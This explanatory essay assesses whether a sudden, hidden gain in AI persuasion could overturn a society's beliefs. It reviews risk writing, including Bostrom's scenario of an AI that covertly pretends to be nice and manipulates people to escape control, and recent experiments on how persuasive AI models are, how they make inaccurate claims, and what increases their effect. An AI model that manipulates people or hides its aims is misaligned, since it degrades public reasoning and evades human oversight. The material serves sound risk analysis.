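# Could a sudden, hidden gain in AI persuasion overturn a society's beliefs before people learn to resist it?

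## What the claim says and where it comes from

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or do. Most discussion of it concerns how AI makes existing practices, such as advertising and election propaganda, cheaper. A few writers on existential risk have considered whether one actor, human or AI, might become far better at persuasion than any person has ever been, use the ability secretly, and change what a whole society believes before people learn to resist. Existential risk is the risk of events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

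*Super-persuasion* is the ability to change people's beliefs or actions far more reliably than the most persuasive humans can. The *first mover* is whoever gains this ability first, whether a company, a state, a small group or an AI system. The *head start* is the time from then until rivals or defenders can match it. The first mover would have to change a *belief system*, which is a set of connected beliefs, values and trusted sources that a group shares and its institutions uphold, such as Catholicism. A single opinion, such as one about fuel duty, doesn't count. *Cognitive resistance* is whatever makes people harder to persuade by a given method, including learned suspicion, prepared counter-arguments, friends who would mock the new belief, and software that filters messages.

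The usual reply is that persuasive ability would instead come by *gradual spread*. It would improve in small steps, many actors would gain each step at about the same time, and people's resistance would grow along with it.

### How persuasive is "super"?

People who write about super-persuasion often mean different abilities. *Risks from AI persuasion* (Barnes, 2021) proposes a test for what it calls highly competent persuasion. A person from a present-day industrial society is told that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce fake but realistic pictures and video, and that it may be lying or trying to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like. The AI passes if there is about a 50% chance that the person comes away trusting it more than other sources of information and would keep choosing it over them for the next few days unless another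 system talks them out of it.

OpenAI set different thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which graded the dangerous abilities of the company's own models. The framework had four levels for persuasion, a category OpenAI removed in 2025. At "low", a model persuades about as well as a poor article. At "medium", it matches typical human writing, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source, or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. At "high", it matches a "country-wide change agent", presumably a figure such as a national leader or the head of a mass movement. At "critical", its content could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief "that goes against their natural interest". OpenAI described this last level as a superhuman threat and a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states.

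| | Barnes's test | OpenAI's "critical" level |
|---|---|---|
| How many people | About one in two | Almost anyone |
| What they must do | Trust the AI above other sources | Act on a belief against their own interest |
| Warning beforehand | Yes, in detail | Not specified |
| How long it must last | A few days | Not specified |

Barnes's test looks much weaker than OpenAI's level, but it requires roughly as much persuasive ability as the argument needs, provided that trust carries over from practical questions to moral and political ones. OpenAI's level requires more than that. Persuasive effects *decay* in the weeks and months after exposure, which would be a serious obstacle for a persuader who had to install a belief permanently in one sitting. Barnes pointed out that people only need to trust the system as an adviser and come back before the effect wears off. A society in which half the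 adults got their picture of the world from one dishonest source would be in deep trouble, even if the source could not talk any of them into acting against their interests. Barnes's test is also stricter than the feared scenario in one respect, since a hidden persuader's targets would get no warning.

A forum post, *Levels of superpersuasion*, sets out a longer scale. The first three levels are subhuman persuasion, the ordinary human (a good car salesman), and the charismatic leader (Steve Jobs, Hitler, Rasputin). Next come two "hypnotic" levels. The first is a charismatic leader in a great many copies, each adapted to its listener, and the second uses methods that seem incomprehensible or spooky. The last level is arbitrary control, where the right noise makes the listener pick up an axe. The author would be surprised by anything above the first hypnotic level, and quotes the economist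 Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no ten words could make him kill himself.

Caplan may well be right, but that would settle very little, because the argument doesn't depend on the top rung of the ladder. On the many-copies rung, most of the strength comes from reach, meaning how many people a persuader can get to listen and for how long. OpenAI built a similar idea into its levels, reasoning that strong persuasion is rare among humans because it takes so much work, while a model could produce persuasive content at any level up to its own skill with almost no effort.

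### Reasons and manipulation

The definition of super-persuasion does not require trickery. El-Sayed and Brown (2024), of Google, divide persuasive AI into rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts, sound reasoning or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information.

This is clear in principle, but it becomes less clear when a persuader can choose among true statements. A system with a vast stock of facts can pick the ones that favour its side and put them in the order a particular listener will find most convincing, and every sentence would still pass a fact-check. *Persuasion Tools* (Kokotajlo, 2020) uses as its epigraph a remark in which Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI risk, imagines such a machine. A user would enter any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and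 the machine would supply the most convincing arguments for it. Each argument might be reasonable, but the user would have chosen the conclusion before the machine found arguments for it, and a listener who weighs them honestly may still end up believing what the user wanted.

Persuasion is also easier to check than correctness. Barnes observed that a developer can train a system to persuade just by asking people whether they were persuaded, but training it to explain correctly requires experts who can tell whether the explanation was right. A reader replying to her post noted that this is a serious problem in philosophy, where people can report that an argument moved them but there is no agreed standard for a correct answer. Belief systems consist largely of moral and political claims with the same difficulty, so reasons are hardest to distinguish from manipulation in the area where the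 argument most depends on the distinction.

Some people would draw the line by results instead. University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces a passage saying manipulation can be good when it serves good ends, in which Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind gives the example of persuading people to give up bad habits or eat better. A first mover convinced of its good intentions would probably prefer this standard. El-Sayed and Brown's distinction concerns the method, so the two approaches can classify the same conversation differently.

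People can learn to recognise a trick, but it is much harder to learn to resist good-sounding arguments for false conclusions without also rejecting good arguments for true ones. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists as a danger in its own right that people may grow stubborn when faced with machines that can argue for anything.

### How researchers measure persuasion

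The standard tool is a randomised experiment. Suppose a thousand people rate, from 0 to 100, how far they agree that their country should build more nuclear power stations. A coin toss then sends each of them into one of two groups. Members of the first group talk for ten minutes with an AI that argues for the power stations. Members of the second, the control group, talk with the same AI about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone gives the rating again. If the average rises from 50 to 61 in the first group and from 50 to 52 in the control group, the effect of the persuasion is

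(61 − 50) − (52 − 50) = 9 percentage points.

A *percentage-point shift* is the average change in agreement on a 0 to 100 scale, compared with a control group that nobody tried to persuade. The control group is needed because ratings can change without persuasion, for example when people think harder the second time or a news story breaks between the two ratings.

Nine points is an average. Everyone may have moved by nine points, or nine people in a hundred may have gone from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the other ninety-one did not move at all. The second result would not qualify as super-persuasion, which requires a system to persuade people reliably. Barnes's test and OpenAI's critical level both depend on how many people cross a threshold, and nobody can work out that number from an average shift.

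Participants also give the rating minutes after the conversation, so it misses any later decay unless the researchers go back to the same people. The rating records what people say they believe, which may not guide what they do. Barnes distinguished beliefs that strongly inform a person's actions from professed beliefs that work more like a badge of group membership. She thought these professed beliefs were probably easier to change and mattered less. Participants have also already agreed to listen, whereas a persuader outside the laboratory has to get people's attention first, so the experiment doesn't test whether a real campaign could reach its audience.

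Developers can use the same procedure to train a persuader. Barnes calculated that $100 million, at $20 an hour, would buy five million hours of people's time, enough for thirty million ten-minute chats, each followed by a question about the person's opinions. Few skills provide so much feedback so quickly, which was one of her reasons for thinking that persuasive AI might arrive before AI that is good at everything. It is much harder to collect data on whether a change of mind lasts for a year or alters what someone does.

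Present-day language models have a natural head start in persuasion, although they were not built specifically for it. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of research on persuasion and deception by such models, attributes this to their training. Developers train them on hundreds of billions of words or more, and have recently begun to deliberately train them to elicit particular psychological reactions from users.

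### Two lines of descent

The sudden version of the idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which listed six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which an AI could use to escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it wanted. The others were hacking, strategising, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, Bostrom used "superpowers" to mean abilities that substantially exceed those of the rest of global civilisation combined. That definition includes a head start, because an AI whose rivals could match it would not have the superpower.

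Bostrom's takeover scenario also involves secrecy. Researchers build an AI that becomes able to improve itself; each improvement makes the next one easier, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. The AI then prepares covertly, pretending to be nice, before it acts openly. Persuasion is one of several tools it uses, and society's beliefs matter little because the AI may simply kill the humans at the outset. The same summary quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He asked whether the gap between a supercomputer and a human might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse than the gap between a human and a mouse.

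Later writers kept the idea of a superintelligent persuader, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) collects some of their statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence would destroy humanity, said in a TED talk that the brain is a good place to look for exploits because people do not understand exactly how it works. Holden Karnofsky, another writer on AI risk, imagined systems that understand human behaviour so perfectly, and know so reliably what to say, that merely letting one send emails would give it vast power.

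Wei Dai extended the damage from the AI's overseers to everybody. His list of unusual ways for AI to end badly included "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane". (A meme here is an idea that spreads by being copied from person to person.) Kokotajlo quoted that line too, at the top of a post from 20 November 2020 subtitled "AI takeover without AGI or agency?". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a human in all areas, and the subtitle suggests that humans could lose control of the world without one.

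The persuaders Kokotajlo described were mostly tools used by people. They included programs that analyse audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He compared ideologies to species competing for territory. He expected the tools to be unevenly distributed, because larger ideologies would have more money and data to improve theirs, and the likely result was a rapid transition to a world of fewer and stronger ideologies. If all ideologies got equally good tools, the balance might not change much. He thought even a tool that made a request 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

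He also suggested that progress might come in a burst, because people may have left some methods of persuasion undeveloped as too costly, risky or unethical. Once the cost fell far enough, someone would try them and improve quickly, and others would follow. But he said at the start of the post that he expected progress to be slow and gradual, with defences improving too, so that society's collective reasoning would get worse without collapsing.

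Barnes, drawing heavily on ideas from the researcher Carl Shulman, looked for the danger in prolonged contact with AI. She found little evidence that anyone can change minds easily and at scale through short contacts, and she argued that evolution would have selected against people who were easy to manipulate. Friends and partners probably do much more to shape a person's views, but their time is limited, and AI removes that limit. So beside her main test she described two "moderate" systems. One is a companion to whom the user becomes attached over some months, and who influences opinions about as much as a charismatic and opinionated partner would. The other is an assistant so reliable on things the user can check that the user also believes it on things they cannot.

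Both authors put numbers on their views, and both presented them as guesses.

- Kokotajlo gave a credence of 5% to the possibility that persuasion tools matter even more than AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. He added that they probably do not.
- Barnes gave 15% to highly competent persuasion becoming technically possible at least a year before AI capable of long-horizon strategic planning, assuming about $100 million of dedicated effort. The companion and the assistant got 30% each. She called these "very made-up numbers".
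- She also guessed that the threat from persuasion, taken separately, was perhaps ten times smaller than the threat from ordinary alignment failure. Because the two overlap, she thought it might be equally reasonable to say that a quarter of alignment-failure scenarios would have a significant society-wide persuasion component.

Kokotajlo's 5% is about the ranking of problems, and Barnes's 15% is about the order in which two technologies arrive. Neither is the probability of a catastrophe or of one actor secretly overturning a society's beliefs. Barnes expected the technology to take several years to spread and have its effect. She concluded that persuasion is a separate problem only if AI progress is fairly slow, because in a fast transition strategic, power-seeking AI would soon follow and use persuasion as one of its many tools.

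The idea reached a much larger public on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "very strange outcomes". The post had 3.7 million views, according to the University of Birmingham page. OpenAI published its four persuasion levels less than eight weeks later. By 2025, Altman was more worried about accidental AI persuasion than about intentional takeover, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

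MacAskill and Moorhouse list super-persuasion under "epistemic disruption", one of many challenges they expect if AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade. They expect super-persuasion because perhaps ten billion dollars a year goes to propaganda and hundreds of billions to digital advertising, where firms can test what works within days. But in their account, *anyone* could recruit the equivalent of an army of skilled lawyers, lobbyists and marketers, so there would be many persuaders at once. They also think AI's effect on human reasoning will probably be positive overall.

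The claim that a whole society could be converted suddenly and secretly combines these two lines of thought. The suddenness and secrecy come from Bostrom's scenario, where a superintelligent AI makes them possible. The idea that the decisive damage is to a society's beliefs comes from Wei Dai, Kokotajlo and Barnes. These ideas can be combined without contradiction, but Kokotajlo and Barnes expected slow change, so their views don't support the whole claim.

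### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. Persuasion far above human level is possible.
2. It can change belief systems, and not only single opinions.
3. One actor gets a long enough head start.
4. The use of the ability stays hidden, or spreads faster than resistance forms.
5. The result cannot be undone.

Even if persuasion far above human level is impossible, AI can still persuade about as well as people do, at almost no cost and at enormous scale. One reply to Barnes's post describes a world in which media that used to move people two percentile points along the political spectrum for every weekly hour of consumption now move them four, and one censor with AI assistance does the work of hundreds. Its author considers that world really dangerous, but the trend would be visible to anyone who measured it.

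If super-persuasion can change single opinions but not whole belief systems, the first mover can win a referendum or talk a great many people out of their savings, but those people will still be Catholics or liberals. A narrow route to wider influence remains, which is to persuade a few powerful people and ignore everyone else. The historical record for this approach is not very encouraging. Rasputin's hold over the Russian imperial couple, as *Levels of superpersuasion* recounts, owed a lot to their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and people who saw his influence murdered him.

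If no one has a long enough head start, several persuaders compete. Kokotajlo thought it possible but not probable that truth would win once every side had the best possible arguments, since two decades of the internet and big data did not seem to have had that effect. Barnes described a pessimistic outcome in which people, afraid of one another's AI systems, retreat into filtered communities that can barely cooperate. That could leave humanity worse at handling other dangers, though no single actor would have overturned a society's beliefs.

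The fourth premise holds if the campaign is either hidden or too fast for people to adapt. An open campaign could succeed if it converted most people within a fortnight, but one that took ten years would have to stay secret for much of that time. If people notice the campaign and have time to adapt, the first mover faces hostile users, regulators and competitors while most minds are still unchanged. Some people think a secret campaign is already under way. *We are already in a persuasion-transformed world and must take precautions*, another forum post, argues that states would develop such methods covertly and that powerful organisations would deny them to everyone else, for instance by corrupting others' data. The post also claims that anyone with enough data can do it, which is hard to reconcile with a few organisations keeping the ability to themselves.

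The last premise makes this an argument about existential risk. It asserts *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer reverse the change of beliefs or of power they live under. A society that accepts an imposed creed and recovers after thirty years suffers terribly, but its future is still open. Barnes suggested that recovery might fail because there is probably a "point of no return" after which those who control the persuasive systems can take over any attempt to establish which AIs are truthful. She also thought that people who had adopted good filters before that point would be protected.

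The argument needs all five premises, so its probability is the product of five numbers, each the probability of a premise given that the earlier ones hold. For illustration, five premises at 80% each come to about 33%, and five at 50% come to about 3%. The conditioning matters because the premises are linked. An AI that had just been through an intelligence explosion might acquire the ability, the lead and the skill to hide all at once, while a company whose chatbot was slightly more persuasive than its competitors' would struggle to get any of them. Much of the argument's probability therefore probably comes from scenarios where AI advances very fast, and in those scenarios Barnes thought persuasion was hardly worth treating as a separate problem.

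## How persuasive AI is now, and whether there is a ceiling

The argument's first premise is that persuasion far above human level is possible. Until recently it was unclear whether AI was above human level at all, because most experiments compared it with people recruited online, who aren't especially good at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared it with expert persuaders. The team came mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. They ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade, and registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

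### AI against expert humans

The first three experiments measured percentage-point shifts in the usual way. Participants had typed conversations about one of ten UK policy positions, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six commercial models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by supplying information.

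The researchers tried to give the humans a fair chance. Besides 132 random members of the public, they recruited 87 of the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues they expected to argue best, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and could win up to £1,000. The third experiment added 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations.

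| Persuader | Shift compared with control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best tournament performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI shifted people by about 13 points. The coaching took place in the second experiment, when 43 of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could argue with it, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and look up what the AI would have written in their place. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be chance. (The last row compares them with the AI in that experiment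 alone. On the same basis, the gap before coaching was 6.0 points.)

No individual human beat the AI either. The best of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments, a coached debater, reached an estimated 9.9 points, four below the AI.

Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, against 24% to 34% after talking to humans. That is a large share for a quarter of an hour of typing, though it presumably includes people who moved from just below the midpoint to just above it, and some who would have changed sides without any persuasion.

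The fourth experiment tested whether persuasion led to action. Participants got a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, and people who had talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more, an increase over three times as large.

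Here, Claude instead told people concretely what their money would achieve, because getting people to act seems to need different methods from changing their opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) tested whether AI could talk people into signing real petitions, and found that conversations packed with information were less effective for that purpose.

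### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To test whether length and speed explained the AI's lead, the researchers added an AI to the second experiment that was held to roughly the debaters' message length and response time. Its estimated lead over the coached debaters was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

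The extra words gave the AI room for more checkable factual claims. It made about 37 per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for almost 90% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for it, the researchers could no longer detect any advantage from being an AI. Participants also rated the slowed-down AI about 12 points lower on how strong its arguments were and how much they learned from it. Their ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell by about half as much.

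Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, and people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that it had lied to them.

Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why a larger number of claims persuades people. Each claim may add a little, or a long list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. How far persuasion could go depends partly on which explanation is right. If people are persuaded by the one argument they care about, a cleverer persuader could go straight to it, but if they are persuaded by the number of claims, the persuader has to keep supplying more.

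Reading time puts a fairly low limit on how much more text an AI could use. Six replies of 294 words total nearly 1,800 words, which would take a typical adult over seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants spent part of that time typing. An AI could perhaps double its output before people stopped reading it.

The returns also shrink as the AI makes more claims. Tripling the number of claims, from 12 to 37, went with a gain of about 4 points. If each further tripling added the same amount, the AI would need about 110 claims to reach 18 points. To reach 22, it would need about 330, more claims than anyone can absorb in a quarter of an hour.

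At equal length and pace, the AI persuaded about as well as a debater who had prepared for weeks. Its superhuman performance therefore came mostly from its speed, rather than from uncanny insight into human weakness.

### From expert level to super-persuasion

The AI moved opinions about 50% further than the elite debaters did, a clear lead but well short of super-persuasion. Its threefold lead in donations comes closer, but people were donating from a £1 windfall. The experiments rule out one version of the low-ceiling view, that skilled humans already persuade about as well as anything could.

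They also leave out people who might do better. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that salespeople, negotiators and politicians might be more persuasive than debaters, and that friends or doctors have a standing with their audience that a stranger lacks. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys. The software also prevented anyone from pasting in text, so the humans had to write every message from scratch, which probably put them at some disadvantage because the result depended on speed.

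Spoken debates would be a good test of the explanation based on claims, because they would remove most of the AI's advantage in speed. A debater who types 54 words in 95 seconds could say about 240 in the same time, and an AI can't talk much faster than that and still be understood. If the explanation is right, the gap between AI and human persuaders should be much smaller on the telephone. In *The Sound of Persuasion*, 4,300 people had phone conversations with lifelike AI agents that tried to change their political views, but the study's purpose was to compare male-sounding with female-sounding voices, so it doesn't show how AI compares with humans.

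Standard campaign advertisements are a more practical comparison. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), with 19,145 participants, found that seven leading models were more persuasive than these advertisements, with Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. In its first experiment, the advertisement was a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chat could run for over eight minutes. The extra time probably explains part of the difference. That may not matter to campaigns, since longer chats cost them almost nothing, but they would have to find voters willing to chat for eight minutes.

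The new results cast some doubt on a prediction made by sceptics. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, treats the essay's predictions about persuasion and forecasting as already falsified or soon to be.

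The donation experiment comes closest to falsifying the claim about persuasion, because donors gave up their own money and the AI did far better than trained humans. But they gave only pennies, to a cause most people approve of, so the experiment provides very little evidence about OpenAI's "critical" level. A proper test would have to try to persuade people to ruin themselves, which an ethics board is unlikely to approve.

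### What makes a model more persuasive

If persuasion simply grew with the size of the model, the first premise might come true through ordinary progress. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, looked for such a pattern. They had 24 models write 720 short messages on ten American political issues and showed them to people in an experiment with 25,982 participants. There was no conversation. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values that a model learns in training. Their estimates give roughly

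effect in points = 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(parameters ÷ 37.9 billion).

Making a model ten times larger therefore adds 1.26 × ln(10), or about 2.9 points. A model with 37.9 billion parameters shifts people by 5.8 points, one with 379 billion by 8.7, and one with 3.79 trillion by 11.6. The second tenfold increase adds the same 2.9 points as the first, although it requires ten times as many extra parameters. These estimates may be too high for the largest models, since models with 7 to 13 billion parameters did about as well as the best commercial models of the time, which the researchers assumed had at least 300 billion.

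The larger models seemed to be more persuasive mainly because they more often wrote coherent English, stayed on the subject and argued for their assigned side. The best models already did all three perfectly. The researchers concluded that short messages faced an "imminent ceiling" of around 12 points.

There may well be a ceiling on how persuasive short messages can be. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 200-word messages written by GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 shifted people's views by 6.1 and 6.9 points. The same models were 41% and 52% more persuasive in conversation, so letting them reply took them past any ceiling on short messages.

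The 2025 work was much larger, with 76,977 participants in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers varied several features separately, which lets us compare their effects on persuasion.

| Change | Gain in persuasion |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computation in the main training phase | 1.6 points |
| A hundred times more | 3.2 points |
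| A newer version of GPT-4o in place of an older one | 3.5 points |
| Choosing each reply for predicted persuasiveness, openly available models | 2.3 points |
| The same, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Adapting the arguments to the individual | 0.4 points |

The first two rows measure model size by computation and the 2024 result by parameters, so their gains per tenfold increase aren't directly comparable, but both show diminishing returns to size. The researchers took 10.6 points as the level of the best current models. Doubling that through computation alone would take several million times more of it, or nearly seven tenfold increases. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data, but it makes super-persuasion through size alone look very unlikely. Among commercial models, size made no reliable difference.

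Post-training, the training done after the main phase, looks more promising. The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training, yet the resulting gain in persuasiveness was larger than the gain predicted from a hundred times more computation. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company changed, and there is no indication that it was aiming for persuasion.

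The researchers also tried their own post-training. They trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a small, openly available model as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. The method helped commercial models much less, perhaps because their drafts were too alike for the choice to matter.

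Tailoring arguments to the individual had a surprisingly small effect, given how much people have worried about personalized propaganda. Some techniques that draw on psychology also did badly, while using facts worked best. Reframing an issue in the listener's moral terms and "deep canvassing", a patient conversation about personal experience, both worked less well than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

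The claims also became less accurate. When told to use information, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% otherwise. Telling a model to make things up led to more false claims but didn't seem to make it more persuasive. The drop in accuracy was probably a by-product of making so many claims.

Finally, the researchers estimated that a model with every feature at its best setting would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 among people who had disagreed at the start, with 30% of its claims inaccurate. The 2026 experiments used newer models and the best instructions known, and found a shift of about 13 points. The issues were different, so the lower figure doesn't show that progress has stopped, but there is no sign of a sudden leap.

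### How much of the effect lasts

In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In their 2026 work, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, most about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, the researchers offered a new £1 bonus after four and a half months and found no detectable effect of either the AI or the canvassers.

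If people lost 60% of the effect every month, practically nothing would remain after ten months. About 14% did remain, so the loss is probably fast at first and slow later, leaving a small residue. (The two follow-ups involved different models and issues, so this is only a rough picture.)

Attitudes to politicians follow a similar pattern. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes experiments in which chatbots argued for a candidate the participant liked less. The effects had weakened a month later but were still visible, and the chatbots seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

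Changes in moral opinions may last longer than changes in political ones, though the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot argued for stricter moral standards with 26 people. Their average rating of how immoral an act was rose from 3.2 to 4.4, on a scale with its midpoint at 5, and was 4.7 two weeks later. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) found that after two weeks, a shift towards judging acts by their consequences had held steady, while a shift towards treating some acts as wrong in themselves had partly faded. Both experiments used small groups, and two weeks is short compared with the ten months over which most of the political effect vanished.

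Decay matters less when a persuader can talk to the same people repeatedly. Suppose each conversation adds 13 points and people keep 40% of the effect from one month to the next. With one conversation a month, the effect would level off at 13 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 22 points, just after each conversation. With one a week, people would keep about 81% between conversations, and the effect would level off at about 68 points, which would be super-persuasion by almost any standard.

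This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption that the tenth conversation works as well as the first. That is probably false, because a persuader uses up its best arguments and the people most open to them change their minds early. Nobody knows how much less persuasive later conversations are, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave that question to future research.

Researchers have begun to collect data on AI persuasion over repeated conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) presents conversations between an AI and 770 people chosen to represent the adult population of Italy. Each person talked with the AI in four separate sessions and reported after each one how much it had persuaded them.

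*Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 3,500 people used AI systems for a month. The systems differed in how strongly they were built to seek a relationship with the user, and people grew most attached to the moderate ones. People also came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. Barnes's imagined companion gains its influence through an emotional bond. The trial shows that such a bond can form within weeks, but using it to change someone's politics would be a further step.

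### Arguments for a low ceiling

The best-known argument that persuasion has a low ceiling comes from evolution. Our ancestors would have left more descendants if they could talk others out of food or allies, and if they could resist being talked out of their own. If there were an easy trick for controlling people, someone would have found it long ago, and people would have evolved a defence. *Risks from AI persuasion* gives this as a reason to doubt that many easy gains in persuasion remain.

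The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues more fully for limits to persuasion in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), which Hackenburg and colleagues cite when they warn that there may be hard psychological limits. He reasons that people keep listening to others only if they benefit from it on average, so people who were constantly deceived would have stopped listening. In his account, people evolved ways of sorting messages. They compare a claim with what they already believe, weigh the reasons for it, and keep track of who has been reliable. He also thinks that people fall back on rejecting new claims when these checks are overloaded, which implies that overwhelming them with words should make them stubborn.

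The experiments partly support Mercier. Facts and arguments moved people more than psychological techniques did, as one would expect if people weigh reasons. But the participants barely noticed which partners were telling them falsehoods, and instant replies of 294 words made the AI more persuasive rather than less. Mercier could reasonably answer that people have little reason to be vigilant about an opinion on UK policy when changing it has no consequences for them. His theory predicts much stronger resistance where the stakes are high, which the experiments haven't tested.

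Historical evidence also suggests that people are hard to convert. Barnes notes that MKUltra, the CIA's Cold War research into mind control, achieved very little, although she suspects it was not careful or effective research. She also notes that only about 5% of Americans switched their leaning between the two main parties from 2011 to 2017. If a short exposure to the right message could convert people, we would expect more of them to switch. The propaganda studies she looked at mostly found shifts of one or two percentage points in the vote, though usually from only a few minutes of television a week.

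Persuasion may also have a ceiling because listeners' reactions are hard to predict. The room for skill varies between activities, so a clever child can play noughts and crosses as well as anyone, while in chess a few people can beat everybody else. Skill helps most where a player can foresee the results of a move. A persuader choosing between two replies can do better than chance only by predicting how the listener will react, which may depend on the listener's mood or on something their sister told them last week. Even the best possible persuader may therefore choose only slightly better than a decent one.

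People who make this argument point out that famous politicians usually rose in one particular set of circumstances and seldom repeated that success elsewhere. They say that once salespeople reach a fairly low level of competence, they succeed mainly by finding the right customers and trying many times.

Hackenburg's results fit this quite well. Elite debaters, even with research and prize money, beat random members of the public by only 3.6 points. For commercial models, choosing the best of 12 or more replies added 0.6 points. If skill mattered as much in persuasion as it does in chess, both numbers should be far larger.

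### Arguments for a high ceiling

The evolutionary argument has a gap, because people evolved to resist persuasion by other people. A person who gave a long, detailed answer had usually put effort into it and knew something about the subject, so it made sense to give such answers extra weight. An AI can produce them without effort. People have had no time to evolve a defense against this, although they may learn one.

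There is also evidence that people's beliefs can be changed drastically. Barnes notes that brain damage, neurological illness and drugs can leave people completely convinced of things that all the evidence contradicts, such as that impostors have replaced their family. She adds that producing a chosen belief seems much harder than producing one of the delusions that particular injuries cause. She suggests that decisions about whom to trust may be close to these natural delusions, which might help explain cults. This is speculative, and damaging a brain is very different from sending it messages.

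The argument from data is stronger. A canvasser who has had 10,000 conversations has more practice than almost anyone, but was never told how far each listener's opinion moved. The debaters were told this in their coaching, and it made little difference, but each had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from. The reward model in the 2025 experiments learned from 56,283 conversations, and Barnes's hypothetical $100 million training budget would cover 30 million, over 500 times as many. Hackenburg and colleagues think their gains from the reward model are probably a lower bound, because their system could only choose between replies written under the same instructions.

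More data would also help with prediction. A crowd may be too chaotic for anyone to steer, but one person with known habits and a long record of messages is easier to predict. The personal adaptation that added only 0.4 points relied on a short profile containing the participant's initial opinion, their explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. A persuader with years of someone's private correspondence might do much better. But if people mostly respond to the same arguments, as the 2025 results suggest, knowing them better won't help much.

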